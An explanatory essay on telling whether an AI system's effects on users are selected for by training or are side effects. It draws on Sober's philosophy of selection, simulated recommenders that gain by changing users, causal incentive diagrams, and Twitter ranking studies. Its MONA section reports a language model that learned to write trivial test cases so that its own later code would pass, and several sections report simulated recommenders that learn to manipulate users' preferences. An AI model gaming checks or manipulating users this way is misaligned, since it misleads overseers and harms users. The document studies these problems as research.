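# How to tell whether an AI system's effects on its users were selected for or are side effects

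## What it means for an effect to be selected for

An AI system that people use directly, such as a chatbot or a recommender (a program that picks the posts or videos each user sees), can change how they behave. Users may stay up later than they meant to, come back many times a day, or rely on the system so heavily that they struggle without it. Such an effect may arise because it improves a number that the developer is trying to raise. It may also be a by-product of another behaviour that improves the number, or result simply from the product being available. These cases look much the same from outside but call for different remedies. For example, changing the training score will do little for a user whose problem is having any chatbot available at 3 a.m.

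In a hypothetical case, a company tunes a chatbot using a score that gives each reply 1 if the user writes back and 0 if not. After some months, one user is going to bed an hour later than she used to.

### Three explanations for a lost hour

Suppose that tired people write back more, perhaps because they are worse at deciding to stop. Replies that keep a user up then make her tired, so she writes back more, which raises the score, and the company's process keeps those replies. Lost sleep was *selected for* in this case because it helped raise the score. If the same replies somehow left her fully rested, the score would drop.

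Now suppose that tiredness makes no difference to whether she answers. The chatbot has learned to end each reply with a question, and people tend to answer questions, so the chat runs longer. The longer chat raises the score and, separately, takes an hour from her sleep. The lost sleep is a *by-product*, because restoring it without shortening the chat would not change the score.

Or the tuning may have had nothing to do with it. She might have lost the same hour to an untuned chatbot that was just as free and available all night. The lost hour would then be a *deployment effect*, one that comes from how the company offers the product or from who uses it. By-products and deployment effects are together called *incidental effects*.

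A real effect can be partly selected for, partly a by-product of selection, and partly a result of the chatbot being available at all. Suppose users lose 60 minutes of sleep a night with a chatbot tuned to raise a score, and 40 with an untuned one on the same phones. Availability then accounts for 40 minutes and tuning for 20. This comparison doesn't show whether the 20 minutes were selected for, which depends on whether tiredness itself raises the score. Tiredness might raise it a little, with longer chats accounting for most of the increase. These labels identify an effect's cause but don't settle who is to blame for it, since even a by-product can be large, easy to foresee and profitable.

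### Selection of and selection for

In the philosophy of biology, Elliott Sober distinguished in 1984 between selection of and selection for: "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects" (reprinted on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). He illustrated this with his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the disc above. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sends the smallest to the bottom. Balls of the same size share a colour, and the smallest are black, so it is correct to say either that the toy selected the small balls or that it selected the black balls. But it selected *for* smallness, not blackness, because only size determines whether a ball fits through the holes.

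Sober (2008) gave more exact definitions in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, part of a later exchange with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms that have it are on average fitter than organisms that lack it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. We can apply these definitions to chatbots by replacing organisms with replies or versions of the chatbot, and survival and reproduction with a higher score.

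Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that natural selection cannot make this distinction. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and every animal with one trait has the other. A breeder could choose animals for pumping and ignore the noise. Natural selection has no mind, so they argued that there is no truth about which of two perfectly correlated traits it selected for. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, accepted that selection is mindless but denied that this conclusion follows. Whether pumping causes survival is an ordinary causal question, like whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's mind. An experimenter can find the answer about the drink by serving whisky without ice, then iced water without whisky. Geneticists do the equivalent when they disable one gene, then another, then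 both.

Sober's reply allows that an AI system's training process can select for lost sleep even if nobody at the company wants tired users and no part of the software represents tiredness. It also allows that a question about selection can have an answer that the available data don't reveal. If long chats and lost sleep always occur together in a company's usage records, the records alone cannot show which of them raised the score, but one of them may still have done so.

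The toy is misleading in one respect, because its balls never change and it works by holding some of them back. Luque (2016) pointed out in *From Toys to Games* that selection often eliminates nothing. He built a small computer game in which each blue ball leaves two new copies of itself per generation and each red ball leaves one. After seven generations there were 547 blue balls and 53 red ones, and no ball had died. The game still selects for colour and not for size, so the distinction does not depend on a sieve. This matters for chatbots because most of their training gradually alters a single model rather than sorting finished ones.

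### Where selection can act on a chatbot

A language model, the program underneath a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of human writing. It can then continue a conversation in many ways, some of them unpleasant. Developers next tune the model. It produces replies, a procedure gives each reply a number called the *reward signal*, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. Having people judge every reply would be slow and expensive, so developers often collect a sample of human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use this *reward model* to score the other replies. In the example, the reward model would predict whether the user writes back.

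These *training updates* are the first place where selection can act. They can strengthen only behavior the model already shows occasionally, and they respond only to what affects the score. Suppose each reply gets a point only for the message that immediately follows it. A midnight reply that leaves the user tired at two may well lead to extra messages then, but the points for those messages go to the replies sent at two. The midnight reply gets no points for the tiredness it caused, so such updates would be a poor way to select for lost sleep.

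*The choice of which version to launch* works on a longer timescale. The company might run an A/B test, assigning users at random to an old and a new version, and keep whichever brings in more messages per week. The weekly total includes messages from tired users, so the launch decision can select for lost sleep even where the training updates could not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general arrangement as an outer loop around an inner one. In the method it studies, several learners train side by side, and at intervals copies of the top-scoring 20% replace the bottom 20%. Simulated recommenders changed their users more once such a loop was in place. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a company's repeated retraining and tuning of settings may also act as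 an outer loop. This could push a system towards long-term strategies that raise profits, even if each model in the series optimises only a short-term measure.

*People's design decisions* can also select for effects. Suppose somebody adds a notification at 11 p.m., daily messages go up, and the notification stays. Carroll and colleagues use the term deceptive design for features handcrafted to exploit users' biases, such as a subscription that is quick to start and hard to cancel. Selection has occurred whether the designer intends the harm or keeps the notification because messages rose, with no view about why. Anyone who claims that an effect was selected for therefore also has to say where the selection happened. If the company kept the chatbot open all night because tired users send more messages, the lost hour of sleep is a deployment effect with respect to training, but the company's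 design process selected for it.

Finally, selection can act on *which users stay or leave*. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Its recommender then scores better without getting better at prediction, because the people who remain are easier to predict. Luque retells a similar example from Sober, in which every child in a class reads at third-grade level because the school admits only children who do, so no child's reading has to change. Similarly, users with early shifts might give up on the chatbot while insomniacs stay, so the average bedtime among its users moves later although nobody goes to bed later than before. Comparing this year's users with last year's would then make it look as if the chatbot had changed people's sleep.

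### Incentives, and what they leave out

Krueger and colleagues define terms for the stages between a possible gain and actual behaviour. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

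If tired users write back more, there is an incentive to reduce their sleep. Training on the next message alone tends to hide this incentive, while an A/B test on weekly messages may reveal it. Even then, a model may not pursue the incentive, because the model is too weak, there is too little data, or another route to a high score is easier. So if a chatbot doesn't affect its users' sleep, that is not good evidence that the incentive is hidden. To address this problem, Krueger and colleagues used deliberately simple test environments, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive its training revealed.

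Pursuit, as they define it, does not amount to selection either. A chatbot might plead with users to stay because it learned to write from novels, in which characters plead. If pleading also happens to raise the score, the system has an incentive to plead and does so. But it learned to plead by imitation, and would have done so even if the company had never tuned it on replies. To show selection, one must also show that the behaviour became more common, or survived, because of its effect on the score. Krueger and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that hiding the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally.

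Carroll and colleagues identify four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Carroll and colleagues define an incentive using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions through features of its surroundings to its reward. The system has an incentive to control a feature when a path from action to reward passes through that feature. By the same test, a user's lost sleep was selected for if arrows run from the reply to the lost sleep and then to the score, and it is a by-product if no arrow leads from the lost sleep to the score. The difficulty is in drawing the right diagram. Carroll and colleagues concede that the choice of nodes and arrows for a given training set-up is often ambiguous, and in 2023 they knew of no work that had applied such diagrams to language models.

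By *intent* they mean that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They take no position on whether it has a mind. The definition is meant to distinguish systematic behaviour from accidents, since a system that is exploring may happen once on a behaviour that would serve its objective and never repeat it. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A user who asks the chatbot to keep her awake while she finishes an essay consents to the late night, and most definitions of manipulation exclude such open persuasion.

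*Harm* needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison is contentious. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it, which depends on what they would have had instead. For a recommender, the alternatives they list are a random feed, a competitor's feed and no platform at all. Deployment effects also depend on the comparison. The lost hour looks like a deployment effect when compared with using an untuned chatbot, but if the alternative is no chatbot, the whole hour is attributed to the product.

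On this account, an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, and a system with a strong incentive to manipulate may never act on it. Even so, Carroll and colleagues expect a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. Showing that a process selected for an effect therefore establishes something about incentives, but not whether the effect is covert or harmful. Lost sleep, for example, can harm a user just as badly when it is a side effect.

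### What picking the best of N does to a correlated effect

Selection can move an effect that merely correlates with the score. The size of the shift is easiest to calculate for *best-of-N*, which draws N replies from a model, scores them all, and keeps the top one, without changing the model itself.

Measure the score S and the effect E in standard deviations from their averages over the model's replies, and suppose the two are jointly normal with correlation r. One can then write

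E = r·S + √(1 − r²)·Z,

where Z is random variation with mean zero that is independent of S. Picking the reply with the highest S does nothing to Z, whose average stays at zero. The average of S rises to m(N), the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. So the average of E shifts by r × m(N). The table works this out for an illustrative correlation of 0.3. Its second column uses a fact given in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026): the best of N replies stands on average at rank N/(N+1) on a scale from 0 to 1.

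| N | Average rank of the kept reply | m(N) | Shift in the effect if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 2.07 | 0.62 |

Increasing the number of draws eightfold, from 4 to 32, only doubles the shift. Suppose replies differ in how long they keep the user up, with a standard deviation of five minutes. Best-of-4 then adds about a minute and a half per reply, and best-of-32 adds about three minutes. Over an evening of twenty replies, that makes roughly half an hour or an hour if the minutes simply add up, which is a generous assumption. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a modest correlation can produce an effect that a user would notice.

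The assumption of normality is doing a good deal of work here. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula that does without it. Let Q(u) be the average of the second quantity among replies whose score stands at quantile u. Its average among the replies that best-of-N keeps is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates on the highest scores, and at N = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. A correlation measured over all replies can therefore poorly predict how selection changes the second quantity, because that change depends mainly on the highest-scoring replies. Gui and colleagues apply the formula to the true quality of a reply, but one could also apply it to lost sleep.

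When the score equals true quality plus random error, the effect of increasing N depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, the quality of the selected reply keeps rising with N. With errors that have somewhat fatter tails (the Laplace distribution), it levels off. With very heavy tails, the top scores come to reflect extreme errors, and quality falls back towards the average for unselected replies. In simulations with N up to 512, quality under the heaviest-tailed errors peaked and then declined at every correlation tested. On real sets of answers to checkable questions, such declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. The product r × m(N) is thus a reasonable first guess for small N but an unsafe one for large N. Effects on users may not follow the pattern of mathematics answers.

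### The editing test

The arithmetic includes a correlation but no information about causes, so it applies equally to an effect that raises the score and to one that only occurs alongside something that does. It therefore measures what Sober calls "selection of" an effect, rather than "selection for" it.

Suppose a reward model scores replies only on warmth, and half of a chatbot's candidate replies are warm. The phrase "I'm always here for you" appears in half of the warm replies and a tenth of the cold ones, or 30% of replies overall. Best-of-4 sampling keeps the highest-scoring of four candidates, so the kept reply is warm unless all four are cold. This raises the share of warm replies from 50% to about 94%. It also raises the share containing the phrase to about 47%, although the phrase itself has no effect on the score. Someone who saw only how often the phrase appeared before and after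 might well conclude that the process had selected for it.

We can test whether the phrase or the warmth affects the score by changing one at a time, as in the whisky and ice example. First, we delete the phrase from a warm reply, keep the reply just as warm, and score it again. Then we make the original reply cold, leave the phrase in, and score that version. The scores below are again illustrative.

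| Reply | Score if only warmth counts | Score if the phrase counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, with the phrase | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Warm, phrase deleted | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Cold, with the phrase | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Cold, phrase deleted | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) set out to measure what reward models respond to. Comparing average scores fails when the texts differ in more than the attribute under study. If the negative reviews in a data set also contain more typing errors, a reward model that penalizes typing errors will seem to penalize negativity. Rewriting each text so that only the sentiment changes would solve this, but the language models that do the rewriting change other things as well. GPT-4o nearly always corrected the typing errors, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effects of sentiment and spelling. Reber and colleagues therefore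 turn a positive text negative, turn the result positive again, and compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typing errors, so the corrections don't affect the comparison. They prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score separately from the attribute under study. Neither condition is guaranteed. For example, a rewriter that makes a reply less warm whenever it deletes a phrase, but doesn't restore the warmth when it puts the phrase back, would break the first condition.

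Later work uses variants of the test. *DynaCF* (2026) starts from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and neutralises surface features of the preferred one, such as formatting, length, tone or stock phrases. It then records how much the score gap changes and whether the preference flips. Because tone is one of these features, the warmth in the example would count as a surface feature. The experimenter decides what to edit and what to hold fixed, and the result depends on that choice. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a reward model's surprising preferences and keeps one as a possible bias only if it passes an editing test in both directions, because a plausible explanation may have no bearing on the scores.

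All of these tests concern features of a text. Lost sleep isn't one, so nobody can delete it from a reply and score the reply again. The equivalent experiment keeps the chatbot's replies the same and varies how much users sleep. A company could pay a randomly chosen half of a group of users to be in bed by eleven for a week, show everyone the same replies on the following days, and count how often each half writes back. If rested users write back as often as tired ones, lost sleep wasn't adding to the score, and the lost hour of sleep is either a by-product or a deployment effect. To tell which, the company would run a separate trial that gives some users the tuned chatbot and others the untuned one, keeps both available all night, and compares when people go to bed.

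## Simulated recommenders that can gain by changing their users

A recommender that earns a point for every click can raise its score by getting better at predicting what people want or by changing people so that they are easier to predict. These are hard to tell apart on a live platform, because nobody can observe a user's tastes directly or rerun the same month with a different learning method. Researchers have therefore built small simulations in which the recommender can do either and every quantity can be measured. Krueger and colleagues published the first tests of this kind, to find out which learning methods reveal or hide an incentive to change users.

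They call two of these worlds unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on one part of a program at a time. In each, the learner can score well either as intended or by changing the inputs it will face later, and it fails if it changes them.

### A wrong prediction that pays off later

One unit test is a prediction task with no users. At each step the learner outputs two numbers, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, and the environment then draws two targets, y₁ and y₂. The target y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target y₁ has mean 0 and variance σ², unless the learner's previous ŷ₂ was above 0.5, in which case y₁ is exactly 0.

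The score is the squared error, so the best guess for each target is 0. Guessing c for y₂ gives an expected squared error of 1 + c². A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the error on y₂, but it removes an error of σ² on y₁ one step later. A learner that always guesses just above 0.5 has a lower total error if σ² is greater than 0.25. A recommender would do the equivalent if it showed a user something she doesn't much want today because it makes her easier to predict tomorrow.

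Plain gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a learner's settings in the direction that most reduces its current error, passes the test. The current error doesn't depend on the next step, so the adjustments push ŷ₂ back towards 0. Krueger and colleagues then applied their outer loop, *population-based training*, to many copies of the same learner, periodically replacing the weakest with the strongest. A learner whose ŷ₂ drifts above 0.5 then gets an easy y₁ and makes a smaller error, so the outer loop copies it. Large populations often failed the test, although the measure of error was the same as before. Failures were more common in larger populations, where at least one learner is more likely to drift far enough, and with shorter intervals between replacements, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

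### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The other unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

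Defecting adds half a point now and takes a full point from the next round. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it passes the test if it defects and fails if it cooperates. A learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to get more later, as a recommender would if it did the same to change a user.

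A simple reinforcement learner, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, almost never cooperated when it trained alone but often did in population-based training. This was true even when the outer loop compared the learners after every step, and therefore could not favour cooperation by adding up rewards over several steps. Krueger and colleagues explain why with an example of five learners that all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 0.5 and the outer loop copies it. At the next step it plays against its own earlier defection and scores −0.5. The cooperators score more because they benefit from their own earlier cooperation, so the outer loop discards the defector.

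They also found this failure in Q-learning without any outer loop. A Q-learner keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average, though in this experiment it chose at random 10% of the time. Because it mostly repeats its last action, it usually gets 0 when it cooperates, having just cooperated, and −0.5 when it defects, having just defected. The average for cooperating can then be about as high as the average for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs the learner cooperated most of the time, and the habit persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But this happened only when the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and set the first round as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise it always defected. The result is evidence that such a failure can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it would.

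Still, it qualifies the idea that scoring only the next response keeps a system from gaining by long-term changes in its users. If the chatbot that keeps people up does so every night, tonight's replies go to people who are already tired from last night. Suppose the company compares two versions of the chatbot only on how often users answer the next message, and each version keeps its own users for a month. The tiredness that one version has caused would count in its favour, even though nobody adds up messages over the month. This gain depends on the system staying with the users it has changed while somebody scores it.

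One remedy is *context swapping*, in which Krueger and colleagues run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to the next copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner to arrive, which raises a rival's score relative to its own. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the failures of population-based training to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped every Q-learner from settling into cooperation.

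### A simulated news feed

The same researchers then built a crude simulation of a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation picks a user, favouring the types most loyal to the service. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts what the user will click and puts one type of article at the top. The user's type then becomes more loyal in proportion to its interest in that article, and slightly more interested in the article's topic, whatever the topic is. The recommender can therefore gain by attracting users who are easy to predict, or by narrowing people's interests.

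Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the same starting population of users. In one condition the recommenders learned only by gradient descent, and in the other an outer loop also copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. Over 20 trials, the outer loop made accuracy rise faster, users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Typically a single type of user dominated the audience within a few hundred steps.

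This drift might be a by-product of accuracy, since a more accurate recommender shows people topics they already like more often, and in this simulation that strengthens the liking. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared equally accurate recommenders. The ones from the outer loop changed their users more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive. Matching on accuracy makes the by-product explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the two groups.

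Context swapping made no clear difference to the drift when the outer loop was present, and it mainly slowed learning when the outer loop was absent. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the population diverge, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in the next. The unit tests don't have this problem because their environments have only two states and all follow the same rules.

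Users in this simulation never get bored with a topic, and the researchers stress that they built the drift in, so we can't learn from the experiment whether news feeds narrow real people's interests. It does show that if people change in this way, adding an outer loop to an otherwise ordinary recommender can make the change larger. This result depended on the settings, and held when the types of user were about equally common at the start and their loyalty changed faster than their interests.

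### Tracing the path through the user's opinions

Experiments of this kind are practical only when training the learner takes little compute. Researchers can use *causal influence diagrams* to look for an incentive before training anything. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use them to analyse a recommender whose reward is the number of clicks. The diagram has nodes for the decision (which posts to show), the reward (clicks), and other features of the situation, such as the user's opinions before and after she reads the posts.

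They define an *instrumental control incentive* by a hypothetical comparison. Let U be the reward when the system makes its best decision, and let X be some feature of the world. Now keep that decision, but set X to the value it would have had under a different decision d, and call the resulting reward U(X_d). The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and for every optimal way of deciding,

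E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where E stands for the expected value given what the system knows when it decides. In other words, part of what the decision does to the reward goes through X.

Suppose the recommender chooses whether to show a user a calm feed or an angry one for a month. The angry feed hardens the user's opinions, while the calm feed does not change them.

| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions hardened |
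|---|---|---|
| Calm feed | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Angry feed | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The calm feed has a click rate of 0.30 and the angry feed 0.40, so the angry feed is the best decision. If the user read the angry feed but kept the opinions the calm feed would have left her with, the click rate would be 0.28. Since 0.28 differs from 0.40, there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. Since 0.28 is also below 0.30, the angry feed is the better choice only because of its effect on her opinions.

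One doesn't need the numbers to see that such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. For the click recommender, the path is

posts shown → user's opinions → clicks.

The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the recommender would gain if it could set them. But no arrow runs from its decision to those opinions, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

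Everitt and colleagues cut the path by changing the reward. A separate model, trained beforehand, predicts how many clicks the posts would get from the user as she originally was, and those predicted clicks are the recommender's reward. The posts can still change her opinions, but her changed opinions no longer affect the reward. In the example, the calm feed now gets a reward of 0.30 and the angry feed 0.28, so the recommender chooses the calm one.

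The new reward doesn't guarantee that outcome. If the angry feed earned 0.32 from a user with unchanged opinions, the redesigned recommender would choose it and her opinions would harden anyway, this time as a by-product. Also, if the predictor learns from people who have spent months on the platform, its predictions may already include the effects of earlier posts, which it is meant to exclude. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, suggest training it on users who have each seen only one post. They add that removing the incentive to change one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a stand-in for it. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change opinions might still have one to change moods, and the same posts might do both.

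The criterion shows only that an incentive is possible given the arrows, not how strong it is, and it is only as reliable as the diagram. It also concerns optimal decisions, which a real learning method may never find. In Krueger's supervised test, for example, if the reward node covers errors at later steps, a path runs from the deliberately wrong prediction through the easier target to the reward, but plain gradient descent doesn't learn to make that prediction. The opposite mismatch can also occur. If the diagram for the prisoner's dilemma includes only the current reward, it has no path through the next round, but some of the Q-learners still cooperated.

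### How much of the drift was selected for?

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) took the idea of cutting a path and applied it to Krueger's news simulation. The outer loop still copied the best recommenders, but it now scored each one as if users' interests had not responded to its recommendations. One version of the score used users' initial interests, and another used the interests they would have developed under random recommendations. A recommender could no longer win by making interests more predictable, but it could still win by building loyalty, which the researchers regarded as a fair reward for good service.

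Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted more slowly under the new scores than under the ordinary one, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation repetition strengthens interest whether or not anybody rewards it. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

These comparisons roughly divide the drift into the three kinds of effect. The part that disappears when the score ignores changes in interests was selected for. Of the drift that remains, the amount exceeding the drift under random recommendations is a by-product of accurate recommendation. The drift under random recommendations is a deployment effect, since it comes from showing people articles at all. Few other experiments separate all three effects. This one can because its simulated population can be restarted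 for each condition.

Farquhar and colleagues also explain why context swapping failed. Learners return to the same populations after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive without removing it. In their runs, it slowed both learning and drift at first, so it would have seemed to work if the experiment had stopped early. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the extra accuracy caused more drift.

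They conclude that removing an incentive is enough for safety only where what is at stake is *stable*, meaning that behaviour with no incentive behind it is unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already encounter many different influences. The simulated readers' interests were not stable, because any repeated topic changed them.

### Predicting and penalising the change

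Where ordinary recommendation changes people anyway, a developer may want to limit the change itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating the change before launch. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. From a user's history, the model infers her current preferences and predicts how they will develop. The developer can then run a new recommender on these simulated users and see how their preferences change.

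Carroll and colleagues use two standards to judge whether a change in a user's preferences is acceptable. One is her initial preferences, and the other is the preferences she would have developed with a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. They score the items she chose under the new recommender by how much she would have valued them with each of these sets of preferences. If she values the items only because the recommender has changed her, the scores will be low. The penalised training adds both scores to ordinary engagement, with equal weight.

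The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle. One recommender learned to raise only immediate engagement, while another used reinforcement learning to raise engagement over the whole series of interactions. The table gives average totals when the researchers had access to the simulated users' true preferences.

| Value of the chosen items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, penalised |
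|---|---|---|---|
| By actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training got the most engagement, but from items users would originally have found worthless or slightly worse. It moved nearly everyone to the same small region of the circle. The recommender trained on immediate engagement moved people in the same direction, though less far. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both standards. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, which a company might not consider slight.

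Real developers can't look up a user's true preferences, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only their learned model of the users. The sum of the three scores still ranked the penalised recommender well above the unpenalised one, but the estimates for the unpenalised recommender were too high. For the one trained on the simulated users themselves, the estimated sum was 8.91, while the true sum was 6.33. Such an overestimate would matter if a company used these estimates to decide whether a product was safe to launch.

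Manipulation was also unusually rewarding in this simulation. The researchers gave the circle two regions where people choose less randomly, so a recommender gains more by moving them there. They also chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive. As they acknowledge, not every real setting will have that property, and real preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, although it still worked fairly well when they deliberately made this assumption somewhat inaccurate.

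Penalizing a recommender when users move away from their initial preferences also gives it an incentive to resist changes that users make for themselves, such as when a user reads a good argument and changes her mind. A recommender that merely gains nothing from changing people has no such incentive. Carroll and colleagues include the random-recommender standard partly because people's preferences change naturally, and they warn against a system that acts to keep those preferences fixed.

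### The same test on a language model

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly warns that a chatbot that adapts to each user might, over many conversations, shift the user's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing only to follow them. The paper offers no experimental evidence for this. Other researchers have trained language models on the approval of simulated users, but the closest counterpart to Krueger's unit tests involves no users at all.

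In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, programming problems to solve in two steps. Gemini first wrote test cases for a problem, and another language model scored them for correctness. Gemini then wrote a program, and its score depended on how many of those test cases the program passed. Gemini could therefore make the second step easier by writing correct but trivial test cases in the first, much as a recommender could make its later predictions easier by changing a user.

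Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the reward that arrives at the second. Over ten runs, models trained this way learned to write trivial test cases. They scored highly on these, but their programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers also trained models with the same rewards but credited each step only with its own reward. These models earned less measured reward and wrote better programs. Both groups tried trivial test cases during training, so the second group could have learned the trick but didn't. This is good evidence that ordinary training selected for trivial test cases because they made the next step easier.

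The result agrees with the diagrams. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained on the total reward has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while one trained a step at a time has none on later steps. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. They think this affected what it tried. Short-sighted training also wouldn't remove every incentive to influence a user. A chatbot that wins approval by agreeing with the user gets its reward within a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent this.

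## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Researchers who study real social media feeds can't reset users as they could in a simulation, so they change how a feed is ranked and leave the rest of the product alone. Lawsuits and official investigations can provide other evidence by forcing companies to hand over documents about what they measured.

### How a feed is ranked

A user who opens a social media app could see far more posts than she has time to read, so a program gives each post a score and shows the highest-scoring ones first. The score starts from predictions of what she will do with the post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.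 TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether she would like it or comment on it. The program multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × (expected viewing time) + …

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an insulting post about a politician, the chances are 4% and 5%. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the insulting post 0.09, so the photo ranks first. If replies have a weight of 5 instead, the photo scores 0.15 and the insulting post 0.29, so the insulting post ranks first.

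Companies can't use a prediction model to work out how much a reply should count, so they try out rankings in A/B tests and keep the ones that do best on a broader measure, such as retention. Selection therefore happens at two levels. The program picks posts with high predicted engagement, and the company picks the version of the program that keeps people using the app. If giving replies more weight makes people stay longer and the company keeps the change for that reason, the extra use was selected for.

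It is less clear which other effects were selected for. Suppose the user is angrier after reading the insult. If her anger makes her reply, the ranking selects for anger. But if people reply to political posts because they have opinions about politics, and those posts also happen to be angry, her anger is a by-product. She may also have chosen to follow people who post insults, and would have read them however the feed was ordered.

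### Twitter's ranking against two alternatives

Many earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but they didn't account for whom people had chosen to follow. Research on YouTube had a similar problem. Later studies found that users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

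Milli and colleagues therefore compared two orderings of tweets for the same people. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets.

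| Measure | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

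Twitter had already found in its own randomised tests that the ranked timeline makes people spend more time on the platform. So the ranking increased use while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it.

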